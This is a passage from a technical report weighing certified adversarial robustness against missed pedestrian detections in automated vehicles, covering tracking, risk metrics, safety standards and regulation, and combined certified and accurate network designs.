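Trackers usually treat detection in each frame as independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call this unrealistic for complex detectors that update frequently. Whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on the object and its surroundings, and neither changes much between frames. In one scene from KITTI, their lidar detector detected a car ahead, missed it for three frames in a row and then detected it again. They think the likely causes were the car's distance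 and black surfaces that absorbed the laser light.

A tracker that assumes misses are independent between frames can drop an object that is still there. In one worked example, a tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and its detector misses the car in 5% of frames. After three misses, the probability falls to 11% if the tracker assumes independence, but only to 87.5% if it assumes that misses persist for a frame or so.

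Motro and Ghosh built this expectation into a tracker and tested it on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles. It raised a combined tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weak lidar detector, but only from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. They suggest that few unexpected misses may remain once the tracker accounts for occlusion and uses low-confidence detections. The experiment tracked vehicles, mostly with lidar, so it doesn't provide a value of $\rho$ for pedestrians on camera.

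Some misses last only a moment. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors are often inconsistent in finding an object from one frame to the next, even when little has moved, and often give different results for the two images from a stereo camera. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines objects that a detector misses in a single frame but finds in the frames before and after. A tracker can bridge gaps like these.

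Misses are more dangerous when their cause lasts. *TRIM* (2026) describes a system that monitors a lidar detector for signs of an approaching miss. The paper lists sparse sensor returns, bad weather and complex occlusion as conditions in which detectors still miss vulnerable road users, and all three can easily last through an encounter.

Certified training might turn some momentary misses into lasting ones. It makes a network's output less sensitive to small pixel changes, which should reduce flicker but may also make wrong outputs last longer. If $m$ rose from 2% to 5% and $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.2, missed encounters would increase fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%. This is speculative, as none of the studies cited here compares runs of misses in certified and standard detectors.

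### Which misses could lead to a collision

Most pedestrians in a street scene are in no immediate danger from the car. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, identified the ones who are by calculating every position that the car and the pedestrian could each reach within a time $\tau$. The time to collision is the earliest moment at which those two regions overlap:

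$$\text{TTC} = \min\{\tau : R_{\text{car}}(\tau)\cap R_{\text{pedestrian}}(\tau)\neq\emptyset\}.$$

They called a pedestrian critical if this time was under 1.7 seconds and the distance under 20 metres. A car at the urban limit of 30 mph may need 1.7 seconds of braking to avoid a collision. Other pedestrians within 20 metres were potentially critical, because a slow car could still speed up. The table shows recall for two ordinary detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data.

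| Detector | Critical (159 people) | Potentially critical (1,126) | Not critical (about 6,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 88.1% | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| FCOS | 91.8% | 87.9% | 64.9% |

RetinaNet misses about half of all labelled pedestrians but only 12% of the critical ones. Average recall is therefore a poor measure of danger. It would fall by less than 2 points even if RetinaNet missed every critical pedestrian.

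Lyssenko and colleagues then retrained both detectors with a loss that gives more weight to pedestrians at greater risk. Recall for critical pedestrians rose to 90.6% for RetinaNet and 95.0% for FCOS, with almost no change in average precision. This is encouraging for reducing $D$ where it matters most, but each detector found only four or five more critical pedestrians. The researchers didn't combine the weighting with certified training.

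In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) found potentially dangerous interactions in real driving data where the detector failed and adding a tracker did not solve the problem. They also found that two networks with comparable performance differed significantly in how many critical scenarios they produced. A carmaker therefore can't assume that two detectors with equal recall are equally safe, or that a 3-point gap in recall means a proportional gap in safety.

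A different measure is the distance within which a network misses no pedestrians. *From Evaluation to Verification*, by Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, calculates it for a network that labels every pixel in images of a simulated daytime street. The network found every pedestrian up to 54 metres away under a lenient overlap requirement (an IoU of at least 0.15), and up to 33 metres away under a stricter one (0.5). At 30 mph, a car covers 33 metres in about 2.5 seconds.

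This would be a useful way to compare a certified detector with a standard one, because it shows whether the extra misses are close enough to matter. However, a network that misses some pedestrians can still get a perfect score on a small test. The test contained 1,196 pedestrians at all distances. Even if all of them had been within 33 metres, a network that misses one in 400 would have had about a 5% chance of detecting them all.

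The choice of test data can hide dangerous misses. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* to the usual practice of scoring detectors on a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, because the subset can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car.

### Weighing one miss against another

The break-even rule treats every failure as equally harmful. To relax that, let $k$ be the average harm from a missed frame under attack, divided by the average harm from a missed frame in ordinary driving. The rule becomes

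$$q > \frac{D}{D+kG}.$$

No value of $k$ can help the certified network if $G$ is zero or negative. If $G$ takes its pessimistic value, $k$ has a large effect, as the next table shows for CIFAR-10.

| $k$ | Break-even $q$, 2/255 | Break-even $q$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 72% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 39% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

One reason for $k$ to be above 1 is that an attacker with access to the camera feed can alter every frame, so a successful attack could last for the whole encounter. In the invented example, only one in ten ordinary misses lasts that long, which alone would make $k$ equal to 10.

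Severity can move $k$ in the same direction. An attacker might wait for a fast road, and a car at twice the speed has four times the kinetic energy. *EPSM* (2025) scores perception errors by combining how necessary it was to detect an object with how severe a collision would be, using a model based on a large set of real pedestrian accidents.

Other sensors could make $k$ smaller. A change to the camera image doesn't affect radar, but darkness, distance or a parked car may make a person hard to detect with several sensors at once. Suppose a second sensor fails to detect 10% of the people the camera misses under attack and 40% of those the camera misses in ordinary driving. Then $k$ is 0.25 if nothing else differs. Adding the sensor makes the car safer with either network, but it weakens the case for the certified one.

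$D$ should also include the harm from false braking. In the earlier invented example, lowering the certified detector's threshold recovered 10 lost pedestrians out of 100 but added 50 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a false alarm does less than a fifth of the harm of a miss. If it does a fiftieth of the harm, the 50 alarms do as much harm as one missed pedestrian, and $D$ falls from 10 points to 1.

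The harm from a false alarm depends on whether it persists, because a planner can ignore a box that appears for one frame. Motro and Ghosh show a false vehicle detection apparently caused by a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together. In their simplified calculation, a tracker that treated four such detections in a row as independent would assign a 99.8% probability to a real object, even if each detection had a confidence of only 0.15.

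Allowing for persistent false alarms improved their tracker much more than allowing for persistent misses. With the strong detector, allowing for false alarms raised the tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6. A carmaker might therefore be able to lower a certified detector's threshold and let the tracker remove many of the extra false alarms, but would have to test that detector to find out how many.

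Published metrics can keep the two kinds of error separate. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) prioritizes detecting dangerous objects and separately considers how much wrong detections disrupt driving. Lyssenko and colleagues describe another approach that counts an error only if it changes what the planner does. This approach is closer to measuring real harm, but it requires a complete driving system, so it can't score a detector on its own.

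### A deliberate attacker

For random hazards, $q$ is a frequency that engineers could estimate from driving records, but a deliberate attacker can choose it. An attacker who can alter every frame in a particular car sets $q$ to 1 for that car, and which network is safer then depends only on $G$, not on $D$.

The attacker also chooses the size of the change. Someone who controls the camera feed has little reason to stay inside the certified set (see the previous section), and larger changes don't count towards $q$. If attackers altered 1% of encounters but only one in ten of those changes stayed within the radius, $q$ would be 0.1%. At 2/255, with the pessimistic $G$, the certified network would then be safer only if $k$ were above about 106.

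Thousands of cars may run the same network, so one attack method could work on all of them. With $k$ at 10 and the same pessimistic $G$, the break-even $q$ of 1.0% corresponds to an attack on every car in the fleet for almost four days a year. The manufacturer would probably notice much sooner and disable the system. Judged by average harm alone, even a serious attack every few years would not justify the extra misses in this example.

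Average harm may be the wrong standard for an event like that. Ordinary misses are scattered across places and years, while a fleet-wide attack could injure many people within an hour and overwhelm local hospitals. A regulator might reasonably give such harm more weight. Multiplying the weight by another 100 would raise $k$ to 1,000 and lower the break-even to about one hour of fleet-wide attack a year. The choice of weight is a judgement about risk that can't be derived from measurements of the network.

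Even if the certificate deterred every attack within the radius on the certified network, the break-even share of encounters under attack would fall only from 9.6% to 7.7%, with $k$ at 1 and the pessimistic assumption about the teacher.

### The inputs that decide the answer

The next table sets out what the evidence says about each input and how it affects the choice.

| Input | Evidence | Effect on the choice |
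|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 3 to 23 points on image benchmarks, unmeasured for pedestrian detectors | Decides alone when $q$ is near zero |
| $G$ | Between −9 and 70 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Rules out the certified network if zero or negative |
| $q$ | Not measured in the studies cited here | Has to exceed the break-even value |
| $k$ | Invented values only | Changes the break-even value by a factor of 10 or more |

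It would be most useful to establish the sign of $G$, because if $G$ is negative, the student loses whatever $q$ and $k$ are. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's accuracy is 70.7% under attack, and its certified accuracy is 64.4%. If a better verifier proved that the teacher is right on more than 70.7% of images, the student would lose at every $q$. If a better attack reduced the teacher's accuracy below 64.4%, $G$ would be positive and the frequency of attacks would matter. Researchers could run the same two tests on an adversarially trained pedestrian detector.

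Measuring $D$ for the people most at risk requires more data than the usual test sets contain. The nuScenes comparison had only 159 critical pedestrians. With that many pedestrians and recall of about 90%, the difference in recall between two detectors would be uncertain by about 6.6 points either way if their errors were independent. That is as large as $D$ itself on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

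## Whether safety standards allow proven robustness to offset missed detections

The main standards and regulations for automated vehicles don't say how many more missed pedestrians a carmaker may accept in return for proven robustness, but they don't expressly forbid the trade-off either. A carmaker would have to justify it in the safety case. An assessor who looks only at total harm might accept that justification, but one who checks each hazard separately would probably reject it if pedestrians were the most affected by the missed detections.

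### Two acceptance rules

Under a total-risk rule, a vehicle is acceptable if all hazards together cause less harm than in some comparison case, usually human driving. Engineers often call this positive risk balance. Under a per-hazard rule, the harm from each hazard has to stay within its own limit. If $R_h$ is the risk from hazard $h$, $R^0_h$ the same risk in the comparison case and $L_h$ the limit, the rules are

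$$\text{total risk: } \sum_h R_h < \sum_h R^0_h, \qquad \text{per hazard: } R_h \le L_h \ \text{ for every } h.$$

The next table applies them to an invented fleet. The figures are serious injuries per year.

| Hazard | Careful human drivers | Standard network | Certified network | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 20 | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Missed vehicle | 60 | 30 | 32 | 60 |
| Altered camera image | 0 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
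| Total | 80 | 61 | 59 | – |

The certified network passes the total-risk rule when compared with either human drivers or the standard network. It fails the per-hazard rule because it causes 24 pedestrian injuries and the limit is 20. Pedestrians suffer eight of the ten injuries it adds in ordinary driving.

The standard network also fails the per-hazard rule, because altered images cause 15 injuries, so a carmaker can't meet the rule with either network. It would have to protect the camera feed in some other way or find a certified network that misses fewer people. The rule does allow some extra pedestrian injuries in exchange for robustness. A certified network with 19 pedestrian injuries would pass, even though the standard network causes only 16.

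The result also depends on how the carmaker divides the hazards. If missed pedestrians and missed vehicles count as one hazard with a limit of 80, the certified network passes with 56. Separate limits for adults and children could make it fail by a wider margin.

The argument for the total-risk rule is that fewer people get hurt under it. In this example, choosing the standard network over the certified one results in two more serious injuries a year. The usual objection is that the rule lets a carmaker shift danger onto people outside the car, who never agreed to it.

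A further, practical objection is that the benefit depends on a guess about how often attacks happen, whereas the extra misses can be measured on ordinary images. If attacks were a fifth rarer than the table assumes, the standard network would cause 58 injuries and the certified one 58.4, so the certified network would no longer reduce the total. Whoever signs the safety case would therefore face the break-even problem from the previous section.

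### What each text requires

None of the six texts below requires a formal proof about a neural network, but such a proof could serve as evidence under all of them, though in different places.

| Text | Subject | Where a proof could fit | Accuracy versus robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Harm from performance limits, without any fault | Evidence about small image changes | No rate of exchange; attacks are outside its scope |
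| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | The assurance argument | Depends on each project's argument |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | The safety case | Depends on each safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | The safety case | Human-driver benchmark, no rate of exchange |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Protection against an identified threat | Silent |
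| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Measures against adversarial examples | Appropriate levels of both, no rate of exchange |

### Missed pedestrians under the ISO standards

A detector may miss a person at twilight even when it is working as its engineers built it. Feifel explains that the two main ISO safety standards for cars cover different causes of such failures. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a software bug or a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system that has no fault. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from these weaknesses. Harm occurs when a weakness combines with a triggering event, such as motion blur.

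ISO 21448 covers the extra misses of a certified network because they come from training rather than a fault. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it mostly leaves out the main benefit of certification, which is robustness to adversarial attacks. A safety case under this standard alone would therefore include nearly all of the extra misses and very little of the added robustness. The carmaker could still claim credit for robustness to natural changes in the input, but few of those changes stay within the certified radius.

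Feifel also observes that poor generalisation and poor robustness are closely related and hard to separate. Both can lead to the same missed pedestrian, so it is difficult to present one as an ordinary performance issue and the other as a safety issue.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. Its introduction rules out detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the range of applications is wide and the technology changes quickly. A minimum detection rate or a required level of robustness would be such a requirement. The document instead offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

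ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which carmakers do for the whole vehicle under other standards. An engineer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to organise the evidence that a network is robust, but the carmaker would have to decide in the vehicle-level analysis whether that evidence justifies missing more pedestrians.

The August 2024 draft from ISO lists "Robust learning" among its training measures, alongside data augmentation and confidence calibration. The list is in an informative annex, so it is guidance, not a requirement. Certified training and adversarial training would each be a way to follow it, though adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy less.

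The published version also covers retraining and renewed approval, and calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. For a certified network, that would mean checking pedestrian recall after every retraining as well as renewing the certificates.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, takes a similar approach. It sets out what a safety case has to address without prescribing a detection rate or training method.

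### The human-driver benchmark

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the two sets contain the same technical requirements but work through different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals.

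UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes the absence of a "single, bright-line performance metric".

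This flexibility lets a carmaker argue that robustness makes up for lower recall. It also leaves "matching a human" undefined. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road-safety regulator that comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. Comparing total harm would amount to the total-risk rule, while comparing performance on each driving task would be closer to the per-hazard rule. Under the task-by-task comparison, a network that detected pedestrians less well than a careful driver would fail, however robust it was.

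The American public appears to want a test of the second kind. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Consumer Reports didn't ask respondents to weigh missed pedestrians against protection from attacks, so the survey doesn't show how they would judge that trade-off. The organisation also warns against accepting broad claims of "overall safety" in place of compliance with enforceable standards.

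A standard, uncertified network would also compare poorly with a human driver if an assessor considered only the hazard of small brightness changes. Changing some brightness values by two steps out of 255 can make such a network miss a pedestrian, but it wouldn't make a careful driver lose sight of one.

The benchmark also compares the car with a careful human driver, not with the other networks the carmaker could have used. A certified detector might outperform that driver and still miss more pedestrians than the standard detector it replaced. The separate ban on unreasonable risk might rule this out, since it is hard to call an extra risk reasonable when a safer network was available, but a regulator could interpret the ban differently.

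The European Union's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles lean towards judging risks separately. Manufacturers must document that, in relevant situations, the system exposes neither the vehicle's occupants nor anyone else on the road to unreasonable risk. A carmaker would find it hard to satisfy that wording by showing that fewer attacks on occupants make up for more collisions with pedestrians. But the wording doesn't define "unreasonable", so it doesn't rule out every increase in pedestrian risk.

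Monitoring after sale could make it harder over time to defend accepting more missed detections in return for robustness. Extra collisions with pedestrians would appear in the manufacturer's reports, but an attack that failed because the network was robust would probably leave no trace, so the benefit could only be estimated. Consumer Reports asks for reports to include the miles driven, which would at least let a regulator compare collision rates before and after a switch to certified training.

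Countries may answer this question differently. China's representative told the UN forum that its national rules build on the draft but add more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA sought views in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on how the global rules might relate to American ones. Consumer Reports notes that American manufacturers mostly certify their own vehicles and that the regulator steps in afterwards. Unless that changes, a carmaker could sell a detector with lower recall before any outside assessor examines the reasoning.

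More specific guidance may come from a draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and to make assessments more consistent. The UN working group expected a revised version at its September 2026 session. A rule for combining different hazards would fit in such a document.

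### Cybersecurity rules

Proven robustness has a clearer role under UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity threats to a vehicle and take proportionate measures against them. If a manufacturer identifies tampering with camera images as a threat, certified training could be one of those measures. AUTOCRYPT describes the new automated-driving rules as consistent with this regulation.

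Even against tampering with the camera feed, the argument for certified training is not strong, because an attacker with that access could make larger changes than the certificate covers. Authenticating the data between camera and computer would protect against tampering of any size on that link, with no loss of recall. A manufacturer that accepted more missed pedestrians would have to explain why it needed certified training in addition to authentication.

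Meeting the cybersecurity rules wouldn't excuse the extra misses either. The manufacturer would still have to show that the automated driving system as a whole poses no unreasonable risk.

### How the EU AI Act applies to vehicles

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing both sides of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it includes adversarial examples among the threats that developers should guard against where appropriate. The article gives no figure for accuracy or robustness, but it requires both, so a very robust system with inadequate accuracy would not comply.

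However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act applies alongside the product law. Vehicle type-approval law is in Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) apply to products under Section B, and Article 15 isn't among them.

The requirements apply to cars indirectly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's full title, which lists two vehicle regulations, (EU) 2018/858 and (EU) 2019/2144, among the laws the Act amends. Those amendments place a weak obligation on the European Commission, not on carmakers, to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

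The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the AI Act in July 2026, amended aviation and machinery law but left this arrangement for vehicles in place. It moved machinery to Section B as well, but the Commission must add the relevant high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, with effect by 2 August 2028. The regulation set no such deadline for vehicles.

It also narrowed the term "safety component". Under the recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or convenience. Pedestrian detection for emergency braking clearly has a safety purpose. A detector in a feature that a carmaker describes purely as a convenience is a less clear case, because the provider determines the intended purpose.

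### Published safety cases for pedestrian detection

The most complete public example is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK is an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians on rural roads. Its safety case follows AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components, and contains all 34 documents the method prescribes. The developers published everything so that others could examine the argument.

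SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its evidence of robustness comes from tests on simulated scenes and a monitor that looks for images unlike the training data, and doesn't include a proof that small pixel changes leave detections intact. The safety case therefore shows how to organise an argument about pedestrian detection, but it offers no precedent for accepting lower recall in return for certified robustness.

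KI Absicherung, a government-funded German project, tried to build a safety argument for pedestrian detection under ISO 21448. Feifel cites it as one of several attempts to deal with detectors whose reasoning nobody can inspect. He concludes that automated driving still has no widely accepted safety argument, and that the argument for pedestrian detection lacks methods and metrics that provide verifiable evidence.

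Feifel relies on evidence other than a certificate, although a certificate is verifiable. His detector compares parts of the image with learned representations of body parts, so an engineer can see why it reported a person. He supports his safety argument with measurements of that structure and with detection metrics that give more weight to people in danger, since a pedestrian crossing in front of the car needs more reliable detection than someone on a distant bench.

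A carmaker can defend certified training better with that distinction than with a claim about total risk. If tests showed that the extra misses affected only people who were in no danger, the network could pass even a strict per-hazard rule. The carmaker would need to measure recall separately for people in the car's path, and test on enough of them to detect a small difference.

The level of automation also matters, because a loss of recall that an assessor accepts in a driver-assistance system could be unacceptable if the same network controlled a driverless car. SMIRK only assists a driver, who is still responsible for braking when it misses a pedestrian, whereas a false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily. In a fully automated vehicle, nobody is watching the road, so a missed pedestrian is much more serious.

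## Designs that keep a guarantee and limit lost detections

A car can run a certified network alongside a more accurate one, which can find people the certified network would miss. Alternatively, engineers can prove a narrower guarantee, which reduces accuracy less. These designs matter most under a per-hazard rule, where robustness to attacks can't make up for extra missed pedestrians. There seems to be no published test of them on pedestrian detection, so most of the figures below come from classifying photographs.

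### Sending each image to one of two networks

A compositional classifier contains a certified network, a more accurate "core" network and a selector that decides which of them classifies each image. If $S(x)$ is 1 when the selector picks the certified network and 0 when it picks the core network, the output is

$$F(x) = S(x)\,F_{\text{cert}}(x) + (1-S(x))\,F_{\text{core}}(x).$$

In *Certify or Predict*, Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021) reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy with this design on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-Dist, one of the best single certified networks, reaches 81.6% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy. The composite makes just over half as many mistakes on unaltered images but certifies fewer than half as many images.

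A proof about the certified network is useless if an attacker can change which network runs. Suppose the certified network would answer "pedestrian" for every image in the perturbation set. An attacker who shifts the selector's decision can send the altered image to the core network and fool that instead. The composite has a certificate only if

$$S(x')=1 \ \text{ and } \ F_{\text{cert}}(x')=y \quad\text{for every } x' \in C_\epsilon(x).$$

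If the core network were also certified and both networks gave the same answer, the selector would not need certification. But in the instructions for the published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, the developers recommend turning off certification of the core network, because core networks are usually too large to certify and have not had certified training.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, built a version for randomized smoothing and tested it on ImageNet. Their selector has the certified network classify an image if the entropy of that network's output is below a threshold. Entropy is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. The table shows results for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.0, which is equivalent to changing every value in a standard ImageNet photograph by about two thirds of a brightness step.

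| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Provably kept by the certified network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 47.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the selector sends 45.0% of unaltered images to the certified network, but only 31.8% provably stay there under attack. An attacker might be able to redirect the other 13.2%. When the noisy votes don't settle which network should run, the system returns an answer only if both networks agree, and otherwise abstains. A car would need a rule for abstentions, such as treating them as possible pedestrians.

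A useful selector has to outperform random selection that an attacker can't influence. To match the entropy selector's 28.2% certified accuracy, random selection would have to send about 67% of images to the certified network, and its clean accuracy would be about 66%. The entropy selector's clean accuracy is 80.0%, about 14 points higher.

The same check suggests that the 2021 result is out of date. Randomly sending 43% of CIFAR-10 images to CC-Dist and the rest to a core network with 95% clean accuracy would give the composite about 89.3% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy. That nearly equals the result of Mueller and colleagues, so combining a current certified network with a good selector should do better.

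In a car, an entropy selector would pass uncertain cases to the accurate network. Those probably include many of the small, distant and partly hidden people whose detection rate certified training is likely to lower most. That rate would recover, but the guarantee would no longer cover these people. The design can't correct confident mistakes, because an image that the certified network confidently labels "empty road" never reaches the accurate network.

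### Averaging two networks

Another option is to run both networks on every image and average their probabilities. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, give the robust network a weight $w$ and the accurate one the rest. If $r_i$ and $a_i$ are the probabilities the two networks give to class $i$, the mixture uses

$$p_i(x) = (1-w)\,a_i(x) + w\,r_i(x).$$

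The accurate network may be completely fooled, so the proof assumes that it gives probability 0 to the correct class and 1 to a wrong one. If the robust network's lead for the correct class is at least $m$ throughout the perturbation set, the mixture's lead is at least $wm-(1-w)$. The answer therefore can't change as long as

$$m \ge \frac{1-w}{w}, \qquad w \ge \tfrac12.$$

Raising $w$ from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the lead the robust network must keep from 67 percentage points to 25, but it also makes the accurate network less able to correct mistakes.

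In a hypothetical case with $w$ at 0.6, the robust network wrongly gives 55% to background and 45% to pedestrian on an unaltered image, while the accurate network gives 98% to pedestrian. The mixture gives pedestrian 66%, so it detects the person the robust network missed. Under attack, the accurate network might give 100% to background. If the robust network still gives pedestrian 90%, the mixture gives it 54% and still detects the person. If the robust network gives pedestrian only 80%, the mixture gives it 48% and misses the person, even though the robust network alone would have found them.

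Mixing works best when the robust network is much more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Bai and colleagues found that the top class's average lead over the runner-up was 0.77 when the network was right under attack and 0.43 when it was wrong on unaltered images. The accurate network's average lead was 0.98 when it was right on unaltered images, so its output could often outweigh the robust network's mistakes.

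The evidence for certified mixtures is weaker. Bai and colleagues combined a smoothed network with an accurate one and compared the mixture with a single smoothed network that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. With the tightest available certificates, the single network certified more images. With looser certificates based only on how fast the output can change, the mixture certified more images at large radii but fewer at small ones. An engineer who wants certificates should therefore check whether a single network with less noise would work as well as a mixture.

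An IBP-trained network would also need a wide lead. With two classes and $w$ at 0.6, a verifier would have to prove that the pedestrian's raw score stays at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ above the background score, whereas an ordinary certificate only requires it to stay higher. Some images with ordinary certificates would therefore not be certified for the mixture.

Later work has focused on robustness measured under attack, although *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) also derives certified radii for mixtures. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the robust network's scores with a three-parameter formula that widens the gap in confidence between that network's right and wrong answers, without retraining either network. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the best single robust network and lowered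 accuracy under attack by 0.87 points. The tests included attacks designed for the mixture.

### A certified second channel

A car could also run a certified detector alongside its main one and have the planner combine their outputs. The result depends on whether the car brakes when either detector detects a pedestrian or only when both do.

The hypothetical detectors from earlier are tested on 100 pedestrians. The main detector misses 10 and the certified one misses 20, and each raises 10 false alarms. The table gives the results for two cases. In the first, the misses are independent and no false alarms coincide. In the second, the detectors share 8 misses and 4 false alarms.

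| Braking rule | Misses, separate errors | False alarms, separate errors | Misses, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Either channel | 2 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Both channels | 28 | 0 | 22 | 4 |

Under the either-channel rule, the car can't miss more people than it would with the main detector alone, so certified training loses no detections and only adds false alarms and computing power. When the channels share errors, though, the second channel finds just 2 more people and adds 6 false alarms, and lowering the main detector's threshold might do as well. Requiring both channels to agree more than doubles the misses, whether or not they share errors.

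The rule also decides which guarantees survive. Let $M(x)$ and $C(x)$ be 1 if the main and certified channels report a particular pedestrian and 0 if they don't. Suppose a verifier has proved that $C(x')=1$ for every image in the perturbation set. Then

$$\text{either: } \max\{M(x'),C(x')\} = 1, \qquad \text{both: } \min\{M(x'),C(x')\} = M(x').$$

The car still detects the person under the either-channel rule, whatever the main network does. Under the agreement rule, an attacker can hide the person by fooling only the main network, which has no certificate.

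When the road is empty, the agreement rule provides the guarantee instead. If a verifier has proved that $C(x')=0$, the car won't brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. The either-channel rule can't guarantee this, because an attacker can trigger braking through the main network. This weakness could matter because attacks that cause needless stops are among those that carry over most easily between driving systems.

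A compromise is to let the certified channel brake on its own only after it has detected a person in three consecutive frames. That would remove many brief false alarms. At 30 frames a second, it would delay braking by about a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. But the guarantee would need a certificate in all three frames. With a 64% chance of a certificate in each frame, all three would have one 26% of the time if the frames were independent, and up to 64% of the time if their results were positively correlated.

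The car has to run a second network on every frame, which could leave less computing power for the main detector. It doesn't have to compute certificates while driving, because a guarantee for a frame holds whether or not anyone has checked that frame.

Two channels that use the same camera share its weaknesses. An attacker who replaces the feed with footage of an empty road fools both. A channel that uses lidar would avoid that attack, but Huang and colleagues cite practical attacks that have fooled camera and lidar together, and their method allows for an attacker who alters both sensors at once.

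They certify the combined output of the two sensors instead of keeping a certified channel separate. If $\delta_c$ and $\delta_l$ are the lengths of the changes to the camera and lidar data, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_l$ are the amounts of smoothing noise, the size of the attack relative to the noise is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\delta_c}{\sigma_c}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\delta_l}{\sigma_l}\right)^2}.$$

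For example, ratios of 0.3 for the camera and 0.4 for the lidar combine to 0.5. Each sensor can have a suitable amount of noise this way, but no separate main detector remains to detect what the smoothed one misses.

### Certifying only dangerous confusions

An ordinary certificate rules out every change of answer, including harmless ones. If the car brakes for both pedestrians and cyclists, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may not matter much. Suppose the pedestrian score can't fall below 2.0, while the cyclist score could reach 2.4 and the background score could reach 1.1. The ordinary certificate fails because the cyclist score could exceed the pedestrian score. But the background score can't exceed it, so the network can't mistake this person for empty road.

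Zhang and Evans train for this kind of partial guarantee. An engineer fills in a cost matrix $C$, where $C_{jk}$ is the harm done when an attacker makes class $j$ look like class $k$. If $J_{jk}(x)$ is a computed lower limit on how far class $j$ stays ahead of class $k$, each image of class $j$ adds a penalty proportional to

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k} C_{jk}\,e^{-J_{jk}(x)}\Big).$$

Setting $C_{jk}$ to zero removes that confusion from the penalty. The ordinary loss on unaltered images still covers every class.

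The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last two columns give the share of relevant images without a proof against the chosen confusion. The first of these columns is for a network trained against every confusion, and the second is for one trained only against the chosen confusion.

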